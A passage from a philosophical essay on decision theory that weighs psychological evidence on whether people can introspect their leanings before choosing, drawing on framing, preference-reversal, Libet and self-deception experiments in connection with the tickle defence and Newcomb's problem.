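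*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) presents the weaker claim that if an agent is free to choose, its act cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent does not choose at random. An agent trying to predict itself has a further difficulty, even if it knows its own code. If it has to simulate its whole decision, and the decision includes running the simulation, it never finishes.

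If Levi and Spohn are right, the metatickle defence faces a problem at its first step, since the agent cannot feed a probability for its own act back into its calculations. Evidential decision theory itself may face the same problem, because Jeffrey defines the probability of a state given an act by dividing by the probability of the act. Huttegger sets the dispute aside and assumes that agents can have such probabilities. The original tickle defence survives better, because a smoker who notices an urge forms a belief about her present state of mind without predicting whether she will smoke, which is compatible with Levi's thesis. Experiments are needed to determine whether she can form that belief accurately and before deliberation alters the urge.

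## Detecting a leaning before deliberation

The tickle defence works only if the smoker notices her urge before she starts weighing reasons. She must already have a leaning by then and be able to find out what it is. Experimenters can often establish that a person has a leaning without establishing that she can detect it. Her quick answers, reaction times or brain activity may predict her choice even if she could not have said what it would be.

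### The bat and the ball

People do seem able to report their initial leaning on a puzzle used by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The psychologist Kahneman (2012), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, writes that "almost everyone reports an initial tendency to answer '10 cents'". Yet only about half of Frederick's students gave a wrong answer (47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at Michigan). If Kahneman is right about the initial tendency, most of the others reported a leaning towards 10 cents but answered 5, much as Ruth leaned towards the canal flat but decided on the other.

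"Almost everyone" may be too strong. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people thought aloud while solving mathematical puzzles of this kind. In 77 per cent of the correct solutions, they started with the correct answer. Some of these solvers may have felt no pull towards the wrong answer, and others may have felt it too briefly to mention.

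Byrd and his collaborators used ten verbal puzzles. In one, you are running a race and pass the person in second place, and you have to say what place you are in now. The correct answer is second, but many people think first. After each answer, the researchers asked participants whether the tempting wrong answer had occurred to them at any point. Participants on a university campus said yes for about six puzzles in ten, and online participants for about five in ten. These figures are uncertain because the researchers named the tempting answer in the question. Someone might say yes because it looks like something she would have thought, which would be self-inference.

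People can sometimes also say where the wrong answer came from. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a blog post about 59 studies by Andrew Meyer and Frederick, Nick Byrd notes that people are often aware of how they reached 10 cents. Most of them seem to have subtracted $1 from $1.10.

So a leaning can be conscious, but the puzzle is an unusually easy case. The pull is strong and nearly everybody who feels it leans the same way, so an observer who has read the puzzle could guess a stranger's leaning. A correct report of the leaning is therefore no evidence of privileged access. It is also little evidence that someone could distinguish a 70 to 30 leaning from a 55 to 45 one. In addition, people who feel the pull are leaning towards an answer they think is true rather than an option they want.

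### Answering twice

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues used the two-response method, in which people answer every problem twice, instead of relying on people's memory of what came to mind first. Participants gave the first answer that occurred to them, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked over a final answer. They rarely changed their answers, but some of them might have deliberated before giving the first one. Thompson's team asked them to confirm that their first answer was the first to come to mind. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, thought this check inadequate because people may have little insight into which of their thoughts came first.

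That is a doubt about introspection itself, and they tried to design an experiment that did not depend on it. They had a separate group read the problems and click an answer at random, which took a little under three seconds on average. They then set a three-second deadline for the first answer, to leave almost no time for reasoning. In other versions, participants also had to hold a pattern of four dots in memory while answering. Deliberation relies on working memory, so remembering the dots should interfere with deliberation even when there is time to think.

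In one kind of problem, participants learned that someone drawn from a group of 995 engineers and 5 boxers was strong. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer far more likely. In another kind, participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. The conclusion could be believable but invalid, or valid but unbelievable. Control problems removed the conflict, for instance by making 995 of the people boxers. The pairs of answers, averaged over four experiments with about 420 people, were as follows.

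| Problem | Wrong both times | Correct both times | Wrong, then correct | Correct, then wrong | Changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers against description | 56.7% | 30.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| Logic against belief | 48.1% | 42.3% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Numbers and description agree | 3.6% | 90.9% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Logic and belief agree | 17.9% | 73.0% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

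People's quick answer matches their considered one about nine times in ten. In the logic problems, participants changed their answers almost as often when there was no tempting alternative as when there was one, so many of these changes may have been slips or second guesses rather than corrections. Participants also tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next, which is hard to explain if they were guessing under pressure.

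These results are good evidence that people have a leaning before they deliberate, but much weaker evidence that they have introspective access to it. A participant who clicks "boxer" after two seconds is acting on her leaning rather than describing it, and an observer watching her screen learns as much from the click as she does. She could force a snap choice on herself and see what she picks, but that would be self-inference too, and it would be unreliable for a moderate leaning such as Ruth's 70 to 30.

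The confidence ratings come closer to testing access. After each answer, participants rated how confident they were that it was correct. They had usually been less confident from the start in the answers they later changed, so they seem to have had some sense of how firmly they held an answer before they had much chance to reconsider it. But they were rating how likely the answer was to be correct, and someone can be sure that she will keep an answer without being sure that it is correct. The pattern is also an average over many trials, so it does not show how much any one person could have learned from her own doubt.

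Deliberation can change a person's leaning on the next problem as well as their answer to the current one. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 variants of the bat-and-ball puzzle. People gave a first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern, then a final answer after deliberation. Thirty-eight people usually got both answers wrong throughout, which suggests that they leaned overwhelmingly towards the tempting answer. Another ten began by getting both wrong but worked out the solution within the first twenty trials. Most of these ten needed to succeed only once after deliberation for their quick answers to be correct from then on. The remaining 14 gave a correct final answer on the first trial, and most of them also needed to deliberate once or twice before their quick answers were correct too.

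This makes a leaning hard to measure by repetition. To tell a 70 to 30 leaning from a 90 to 10 one, a researcher needs many choices from the same person, but thinking about the early choices may change that person's leaning in the later ones. Thinking on Sunday could also change what Ruth leans towards on Monday, and a correct report of Saturday's leaning would then be out of date.

Ruth's choice, unlike a puzzle, may have no correct answer. But quick and considered responses also seem to agree fairly often when people choose between options. Voudouri, Bialek and De Neys (2023), in *Risky Decision-Making*, applied the two-response method to two games with a risky and a safe option, and found that people already made advantageous risky choices intuitively. One might expect such choices to need deliberation, because a gamble can be favourable even when a loss is likely. A gamble with a 10 per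 cent chance of winning $100 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $10 is worth a dollar on average, yet most people would refuse it, according to Voudouri, Białek and De Neys (2024), in *Fast & slow decisions under risk*. De Neys (2023), in his review *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites an analysis of experiments on sharing money in which limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by only 3.1 per cent on average.

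This agreement makes introspection hard to test. If Ruth answers Owen's question about her leaning by comparing the flats again, and deliberation changes only one choice in ten, she will name the right flat about nine times in ten without detecting her leaning. A fair test would focus on cases where a person's quick and considered choices differ, and would collect her report before she makes the considered one.

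### People who say they are undecided

Ruth can at least say that she is leaning. Silvia Galdi, Luciano Arcuri and Bertram Gawronski (2008), in *Automatic Mental Associations Predict Future Choices of Undecided Decision-Makers*, studied people who said they had not made up their minds. They tested 129 residents of Vicenza, in northern Italy, where the United States wanted to enlarge a military base. The residents said whether they were for the plan, against it or undecided, and answered questions about its likely consequences. They also sorted pictures of the base and pleasant or unpleasant words on a computer by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts faster when the base shares a key with the pleasant words presumably associates it with good things. The residents repeated the questions and the sorting task a week later.

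Among undecided residents, the associations measured in the first week predicted the opinions they expressed in the second, even after the researchers controlled for the beliefs they had reported at the start. Among residents who had already decided, reported beliefs instead predicted how their associations would change. Some undecided people seem to have had a leaning that the computer task could detect but that they did not mention.

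The central result calls for caution, partly because it rests on a small group, the minority of residents who were undecided. The task also measures an association rather than a probability of choosing. Later work by Galdi and her colleagues suggested that undecided people tend to seek out information that fits their associations. If so, a resident who associated the base with bad things might have had no leaning in the first week and acquired one by reading mostly unfavourable news in the second.

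Malte Friese and colleagues (2012), in *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?*, tested the idea on real elections in the United States and Germany. Self-reported attitudes predicted votes better than association tests did, for both undecided and decided voters. The association tests predicted the votes of undecided voters less well than those of decided voters. This result makes it hard to treat the Vicenza finding as a general fact about undecided people, although voting differs from stating a view about a local base, and these voters may have thought about the candidates for months.

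Even if the finding is sound, the study did not test what undecided residents could have reported. Galdi and her colleagues asked them whether they had made up their minds, and someone can truthfully say no while knowing that she leans against the base. An undecided resident might have said "60 to 40 against" if the form had allowed that answer.

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, showed people pictures of members of several social groups and asked them to predict their scores on five upcoming association tests of a similar kind. The correlation between each person's five predictions and five scores averaged more than 0.5, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Prior experience of the test made little difference. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, given that many psychologists had assumed these tests measure attitudes people are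 unaware of, partly because the scores agree poorly with the attitudes people state on questionnaires.

Participants might have predicted their scores from knowing how people in general respond. Hahn and his colleagues checked this and found that participants' predictions for themselves contained information about their own scores beyond what their ideas about others provided. This is better evidence of access than anything in the Vicenza study, because it compares participants' reports with a separate measurement of what they reported. But the study did not include a full observer comparison, so a friend who had known the participant for years might have predicted the scores as well. Carruthers could also argue that participants noticed a slight warmth or discomfort when they looked at the pictures and interpreted it, which would be access to a feeling rather than to the attitude behind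 it.

The correlation also depends more on the order of a person's five scores than on their size. Someone who predicts mild biases throughout can have a perfect correlation even if all her biases are strong, as long as she ranks them correctly. Lewis's worry about agents who cannot tell the strength of their desires would still apply to her. And since Hahn's participants predicted their reactions to social groups rather than a choice, the experiment is evidence that people have access to one possible ingredient of a leaning.

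Ap Dijksterhuis made a stronger claim about hidden preferences, arguing that people can settle complex choices unconsciously while they attend to something else. In one of his experiments, 60 per cent of participants picked the best of four cars after a distraction, against 25 per cent after conscious deliberation. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from a book sceptical of such claims, reports that other researchers often failed to repeat the result. In an experiment with almost 400 people, distraction gave no advantage. In other studies, most people chose the option predicted by their own ratings of what mattered to them, whether they chose at once, after thinking or after a distraction. This suggests that people can have a leaning without first letting an unconscious process run its course, and that the leaning often matches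 priorities they can state.

### Brain activity before an act

Newcomb's predictor seems to know an agent better than she knows herself. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, grants that this looks odd, since one might think that nobody could guess a person's choice better than she can just before making it. Hoang cites Benjamin Libet's experiments as a reason to doubt that assumption.

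Libet and his colleagues (1983) asked five people to flex a hand or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity that builds up before voluntary movements. For movements that people described as spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, while the reported wish to move came only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts to prepare an act roughly a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to act.

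Many critics have questioned whether people can time a wish so precisely. Even if they can, this task gave participants very little to lean towards, because they had already agreed to move and only had to pick a moment. The measurement therefore concerns when an urge becomes conscious, not whether someone can tell which of two options she is more likely to choose.

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, added a second option. Fourteen people lay in a scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They reported when they had decided by identifying which letter was on a screen at that moment. A computer program trained on the scans predicted which button they would press from activity up to seven seconds before the reported decision. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give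 50. Because the blood-flow signal lags behind the activity of brain cells, the researchers thought the true lead might be as long as ten seconds.

A predictor like that would be accurate enough for Newcomb's problem and would leave more time for deliberation than the brain signals that Neal dismissed. But Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) showed that a program could do about as well from a person's previous button presses alone, since people are poor at producing random sequences. The scans may therefore have reflected a habit of switching sides after a few presses on the same one, rather than a hidden decision. If so, a participant who remembered her last few presses might have predicted herself about as accurately, without any special insight into her brain.

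Soon and his colleagues asked participants when they had decided, not which way they were leaning seven seconds beforehand. Someone who is 60 percent likely to choose one option has not yet decided, so her report of a later decision is compatible with the scans. To show that participants lacked access to the earlier leaning, the researchers would have had to interrupt them, ask them to guess what they would choose, and find that they guessed less accurately than the program.

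Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) offered a different explanation of Libet's signal in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. They suppose that activity in the brain drifts up and down at random, and that a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. If $x_t$ is the level of activity at time $t$, then a moment $\Delta t$ later it is

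$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (I - kx_t)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $I$ is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The leak $kx_t$ pulls the level back down as it rises, $\xi_t$ is a random number drawn afresh at each step, and $c$ sets the size of the random fluctuations. Without these fluctuations the level would settle at $I/k$, just below the threshold, but they make it wander around that value until a run of upward fluctuations carries it across the threshold.

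Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before. Every recording in that average ends with the activity crossing the threshold, so the average climbs towards the threshold even before any decision to move. Averaging a river's height over the days before each flood would likewise show a steady rise, even though many similar rises end without a flood. Schurger's team tested the idea by sometimes interrupting people with a click, at which they had to move at once. The fastest responses tended to come when the signal had already drifted in the direction of movement, as the model predicts.

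On this account, Libet's participants may not have been late in noticing their decisions. If a decision happens at about the moment the level crosses the threshold, they had no earlier decision to notice. They still had something like a leaning, because a person whose level is high is more likely to move in the next second than one whose level is low. Neither the model nor the click experiment shows whether a person can feel that difference.

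It is also unclear how far any of this applies to choices people care about. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, had 18 people choose repeatedly between pairs of charities. In some trials, the chosen charity could receive $1,000 and the other would get nothing. In others, both would receive $500 whichever the participant picked, so the choice was arbitrary. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or greatly reduced before the consequential ones.

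Participants could have leaned towards one charity even without a readiness potential. Before making any choices, they rated how much they would like to support each charity, and when their choice determined where the money went, they mostly chose the one they had rated higher. The ratings may already have involved some deliberation, so they are not a pure measure of a leaning. But for a choice like Ruth's, asking her beforehand how much she likes each flat would probably predict her choice better than measuring her readiness potential.

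## Preferences that depend on how the question is put

Asking Ruth how much she likes each flat is a good way to predict her choice only if her answer does not depend much on the wording of the question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that answers like hers often do depend on the wording. Their experiments mostly tested whether people choose consistently, and rarely compared what people said about their leanings with a separate measure of those leanings. Concluding from inconsistent choices that people do not know their own preferences therefore takes a further argument, which is stronger for some of the experiments than for others.

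### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

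| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life adds less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving $x$ lives has a value of $\sqrt{x}$ and losing them a value of $-\sqrt{x}$. Then

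$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2$$

$$-\sqrt{400} = -20 \;<\; -\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx -16.3$$

so the same person takes the certain option when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths. Her attitudes to gains and losses have not changed. The wording has moved her reference point from everyone dying to nobody dying.

The effect is robust, though probably smaller than first reported. Richard Klein and his collaborators repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a clear effect about half the original size. The psychologist David Mandel raised a more basic objection. He argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, A is better than C, and choosing them at different rates is not inconsistent. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when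 the wording included "exactly". But people who see both original versions do seem to regard them as the same problem. According to Kahneman, they almost always conclude that the same action is right in both.

The percentages describe groups, and nobody in the original experiment answered both versions. If each student had a fixed answer to each version, at least half of them must have had different answers to the two, because the share choosing the certain outcome fell by 50 percentage points. But the figures would look the same if every student had a 72% chance of choosing the certain outcome under one wording and a 22% chance under the other. The results don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

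### What inconsistency says about self-knowledge

An argument from these results to a failure of introspection might go like this:

1. Someone who had a settled preference between the two programmes, and could inspect it, would follow it under either wording.
2. Many people choose differently under the two wordings.
3. So many people either have no settled preference between the programmes or cannot inspect the one they have.

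This argument is reasonable for preferences that are supposed to hold however someone describes the options. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call that requirement invariance and treat it as a criterion of rational choice. But a leaning is only a tendency to pick one option in the current situation, which includes the wording of the question. A student who had read about lives saved and said "I'm leaning towards A" would probably have been right, as would one who had read about deaths and said she was leaning towards D. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask for such reports, so their results do not show how accurate the reports would have been.

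Ruth's flats make the difference easier to see. Her choices gave rent a weight of −0.008 per pound, which put her at about 71 per cent for the canal flat. Suppose that this is her weight when a letting agent tells her that the hill flat would save her £150 a month. Another agent tells her that the canal flat would cost her £150 more. People tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, so suppose that this doubles the weight to −0.016. Then

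$$V = -2.4 + 0.5 + 1.6 = -0.3$$

and her chance of picking the canal flat falls to about 43 per cent. If she tells the first agent that she is leaning clearly towards the canal flat, and the second that she is leaning slightly towards the hill flat, both reports are correct. Conversely, a tenant who always takes the cheaper flat, whatever anyone says about it, may sincerely believe that she leans towards the bigger one. Consistency and accurate self-report are separate abilities, and a person can have either without the other.

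Ruth may well fail to notice that the agents' wording made the difference. Kahneman compares framing to an ambiguous mark that people read as a letter when it appears among letters and as a number when it appears among numbers. People who see only one version get no hint that they could have read it differently, and they likewise tend to adopt whatever description they receive without trying others. He cites work by Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir in which more thoughtful people were more consistent when they saw both versions of a problem, but had no such advantage when they saw only one. A student who introspected carefully after reading about lives saved would have found an attraction to A, but not the attraction to D that she would have felt had she read about deaths.

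In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman describes the operations of intuition as typically "not available to introspection", yet he also relies on people's reports of their first impulse in the bat-and-ball puzzle. These are consistent if people can notice what intuition produces without noticing how it does so. On this view, a person might report a leaning correctly while being wrong about the causes of her choice.

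People can also overlook the combined result of their preferences. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together: between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance to win $240 and a 75 per cent chance to lose $760. The other two options together give a 25 per cent chance to win $250 and a 75 per cent chance to lose $750, which is better whether people win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed these two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Those who picked the worse combination might still have described each of their two preferences accurately.

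### Choosing and pricing

A stated price comes closer to being a self-report. If Ruth says she would not give up a lease for less than £500, she is telling us how strongly she wants to keep it, and we can check by offering her £400.

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's prices for bets with their choices between them. One safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. A long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average. People often chose the safe bet but asked for more money to part with the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

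Such a preference reversal seems to imply that a person values each bet more than the other. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman worked out where the inconsistency lies. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. The researchers offered each bet against an amount of cash between the two prices, say $4. If she takes the long shot over the $4 and the $4 over the safe bet, both choices match her prices, but they form a circle with her original choice of the safe bet over the long shot. Otherwise, she has priced the long shot too high, if she takes the $4 over it, or the safe bet too low, if she takes it over the $4.

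Only about 10 per cent of the reversals were circular. In roughly two-thirds, people had only overpriced the long shot. In the rest, they had underpriced the safe bet, sometimes while also overpricing the long shot. The typical participant therefore gave $6 as the least she would accept for the long shot, but this was false, because she preferred $4 to the bet when she had to choose.

This is more direct evidence against self-knowledge than the disease problem, because a person's stated preference conflicts with her own choices. The three researchers favoured the explanation that people give more weight to the dollar amounts in a bet when they have to answer in dollars. If so, the error is more about how strongly people value an option than about which option they prefer. A person could correctly sense that she was leaning towards the safe bet and still put the wrong price on the long shot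 by a wide margin. This is more than a minor error for decision theories that require an agent to know how strong her desires are, as the tickle defence does.

Preference reversals have persisted despite serious attempts to eliminate them. Lichtenstein and Slovic found them again among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino in 1973. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that poor experimental method caused them, but in 1979 found them even when participants played for real money. James Cox and Grether later found that the reversals largely faded when people took part in repeated auctions, where they saw the consequences of their prices. People may therefore learn to state better prices by watching how their bids turn out rather than by looking inward.

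### When people do not know the outcome

Another inconsistency appears when people have to choose before they learn some fact. Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could also pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days. Of the students told to imagine they had passed, 54 per cent bought the holiday, as did 57 per cent of those told to imagine they had failed. Of those told they would not learn their result until the day after the offer expired, 32 per cent bought it and 61 per cent paid the $5 to wait.

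Tversky and Shafir called this a disjunction effect, in which people prefer one option if an event happens, and also if it does not, but prefer another while they do not know. Their explanation is that a student who has passed wants a holiday as a reward and one who has failed wants it as a consolation, but a student who is waiting has neither reason yet. A student who would buy the holiday whatever her result has nothing to gain by paying $5 to put off the decision until she knows it. If she pays anyway, she probably does not know what she would choose in each case, or has not asked herself.

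In 2021, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues reproduced the holiday result but not the effect in another of the original problems, about playing a gamble twice. In the original study, 69 per cent of people accepted a second gamble after winning the first, 59 per cent after losing it, and only 36 per cent when they did not know the outcome. Anton Kühberger and colleagues had also failed to find this effect in 2001.

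Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, looked for the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Eighty students played a series of games by computer, each against a different opponent. Competing earned a player more than cooperating, whatever the opponent did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both competed. In some games, players learned their opponent's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the opponent had competed, 16 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know.

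If a player who does not know simply averages over the two possibilities, and $q$ is the probability that her opponent has cooperated, then

$$P(\text{cooperate}) = 0.16\,q + 0.03\,(1-q)$$

which must lie between 3 and 16 per cent. No value of $q$ gives 37. In about a quarter of cases, the same player competed under each known outcome but cooperated when she did not know. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues obtained a very similar result in 2006, with rates of 9, 16 and 34 per cent, while Shu Li and John Taplin had found a weaker effect in 2002.

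The same paper contains the Newcomb experiment in which most people took one box. The transparent box held $20, and the other held either $250 or nothing. Few people would leave the $20 behind if they could see into both boxes, so most participants seem to have made a choice they would not have made had they known what was in the other box, whether it held $250 or nothing. Shafir and Tversky count this as another failure to think through the possibilities one at a time.

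But an evidentialist would also take one box. Given the success rates that participants heard, she would value one box at 0.92 × $250 = $230 and both at 0.17 × $250 + $20 = $62.50. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who thinks that others reason as she does may treat her own cooperation as a sign that her opponent has cooperated. Once she learns what the opponent did, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she competes. The averaging formula does not apply to her because $q$ depends on her own act. Shafir and Tversky suggested that some people act as though they could influence an outcome while knowing that they cannot, and called this quasi-magical thinking. The choices alone do not show whether players would have recognised this as their reason.

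Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, found similar reasoning about elections. They asked 315 students to imagine belonging to a party with four million supporters, in a state with another party of the same size and four million independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the result. Others read that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. One vote has the same effect in both cases, but in the second a supporter can take her own decision to vote as a sign that people like her will vote too. More students in the second group said they would vote. Wikisum's student notes on the paper, *Quattrone and Tversky*, point out that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire. The paper's other experiment measured what people did and asked them whether they had meant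 to do it.

### An arm in cold water

According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), Quattrone and Tversky told 38 undergraduates that they were studying the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water until the pain became intolerable. The researchers then told them that people have one of two types of heart, one of which brings more illness and an earlier death, and showed them charts of how long people with each type live. Some students heard that people with the healthy type can tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and the others heard that such people tolerate it for less time. Everyone then rode an exercise bike for a minute and put an arm back in the water.

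The story about hearts was false, but most students' tolerance changed in the direction that would have been good news if it were true. Because the two groups changed in opposite directions, neither numbness nor the effect of exercise can explain the result. Keeping an arm in the water or taking it out early could not have improved the students' hearts, and at most could have given them better evidence about their hearts.

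Quattrone and Tversky then asked the students whether they had tried to change how long they lasted. Only nine said they had. Of those nine, just two concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, while most of the students who denied trying reached that conclusion. This is what one would expect if students who know they kept their arm in the water to get a good result realize that the result is weak evidence about their heart.

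Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, express this in a model. Let $\theta$ be a trait that matters to a person but that she cannot discover by introspection, here her sensitivity to cold, and let $v(\theta)$ be how glad she would be to learn that it had a given value. Choosing an action $x$, such as a number of seconds in the water, changes her probabilities for the trait from $p(\theta)$ to $p(\theta \mid x)$. The value of the news is then

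$$\sum_\theta v(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid x) - \sum_\theta v(\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

and she picks the action with the best total of this and its ordinary costs and benefits. Suppose that a good sign is worth 10 to her and a bad one 0, that she starts out at 50 per cent, and that ten more seconds would take her to 70 per cent. The news is worth 7 − 5 = 2, so she holds on if the extra pain costs her less than 2. If she already knew the trait, her probabilities would not move and the news would be worth nothing. The same would happen if she realised that she was holding on for the sake of the news and discounted the evidence accordingly.

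The experiment therefore threatens the tickle defence's assumption that an agent knows every belief and desire through which a common cause could affect her act. A student who knew that the wish for a healthy heart was keeping her arm in the water would have had no reason to keep it there. If that wish did move her, she probably did not know it. Of all Tversky's experiments, this one gives the strongest reason to doubt such self-knowledge, because it compares what people said they were trying to do with what they did.

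Researchers disagree about what exactly the students failed to know. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of those who denied trying also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the results can be explained without this second belief. The students wanted good news and believed that a change in tolerance would provide it, and this desire and belief could have shaped their behaviour without any belief about what they were doing. Mele compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifted the students' tolerance must have registered both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they needed to last. But a process in the mind could register both without the student having access to it.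 On either account, a student who sincerely denied trying was wrong about what she was doing, though she may have known that she wanted a healthy heart.

The denials have other possible explanations. Some students may have been too embarrassed to admit cheating on a medical test. That would not explain why so many of the students who denied trying believed the good news. But only nine students admitted trying, so the comparison between the two groups is shaky. The story may also have changed how painful the water felt, since pain depends partly on expectation. In that case, the students who denied trying to last longer would have been right, and wrong only if they thought the story had no effect on them.

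Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, later addressed some of these doubts by having participants rate their own effort. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when pain tolerance supposedly predicted how good their skin would be in future, but their effort ratings changed in the opposite direction. The researchers found the same pattern in a search for hidden pictures that supposedly revealed self-control. They suggest that people are usually unsure how far an action is freely chosen and how far it is due to something outside their control, and that they settle on whichever answer flatters them. Consistent with this, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, found such self-deception in a dot-tracking task only when the feedback was vague.

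This leaves room for accurate self-knowledge where the facts are harder to be vague about. It is much harder to be vague about whether one has decided to sign a lease than about whether one could have stood the cold for another five seconds. Ruth also has no particular wish to believe that she leans towards one flat, unless she wants to see herself as someone who doesn't care about money.

### Leanings that the question creates

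Slovic and others drew the more radical conclusion from preference reversals that people often have no stored preference to consult. A constructed preference is one that a person forms in answering a question. If all of Ruth's preferences were like this, she might seem to have had no leaning on Saturday until Owen asked about it, and so nothing to inspect.

The evidence that people construct their preferences when asked is strongest for unfamiliar choices. Hardly anyone has a view about epidemic programmes or a 33 per cent chance of $16 before taking part in an experiment. Even then, people do not construct preferences arbitrarily. When Tversky and Kahneman made it obvious that one pair of gambles was better than another, all 86 participants chose the better pair. Ruth, too, has stable concerns about rent and travel when she considers the flats, even if the wording of the question affects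 how much each one counts.

Ruth may already have had a leaning even if she constructed her preference when asked. She can be 70 to 30 in favor of one option before anything in her mind represents those odds, just as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone puts it in water. But there may have been nothing in her mind yet for an inner sense to detect, and she might have been able to discover her leaning only by starting to choose. This is a difficulty for theories that require an agent to read her leaning before she deliberates.

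The difficulty is smaller once someone has asked the question. By then Ruth has heard one description of the flats, which has made her lean somewhat towards one of them, and she may be able to report that leaning before she weighs anything up. Her report can be right for that wording even though she does not know that the wording caused her leaning. An experiment could test separately whether people know their leaning and whether they know how the wording affects it. Researchers would randomly give people one of two wordings, ask for the odds that they would pick each option, and compare those odds with choices under the same wording. They would then ask people to predict what they would have chosen under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman's results give reason to expect large errors in the second prediction, but provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the first.

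An agent facing Newcomb's problem might need to know both which way she is leaning and whether that depends on how the choice is described. Suppose the predictor examined her by asking whether she would give up a sure $1,000, and she now thinks of the choice as a chance to win a million. She may have leaned towards two boxes then and towards one box now. If she reads her present leaning correctly but does not realise that it depends on the description, she will draw the wrong conclusion about what the predictor saw. The tickle defence can still hold for an ideally rational agent, whose leaning would be the same under both descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, say that the modern theory of risky choice was meant as a model of such an agent, not a description of real people.

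## Explanations people give after choosing

People can usually explain a choice even when they have not noticed that the wording of a question swayed them. If a letting agent's phrasing put Ruth off the canal flat, she would probably say it was too expensive. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such explanations are often wrong, and that people arrive at them much as a stranger would. Most of their evidence concerns the causes of past actions, so it applies only indirectly to intended choices.

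### Products and processes

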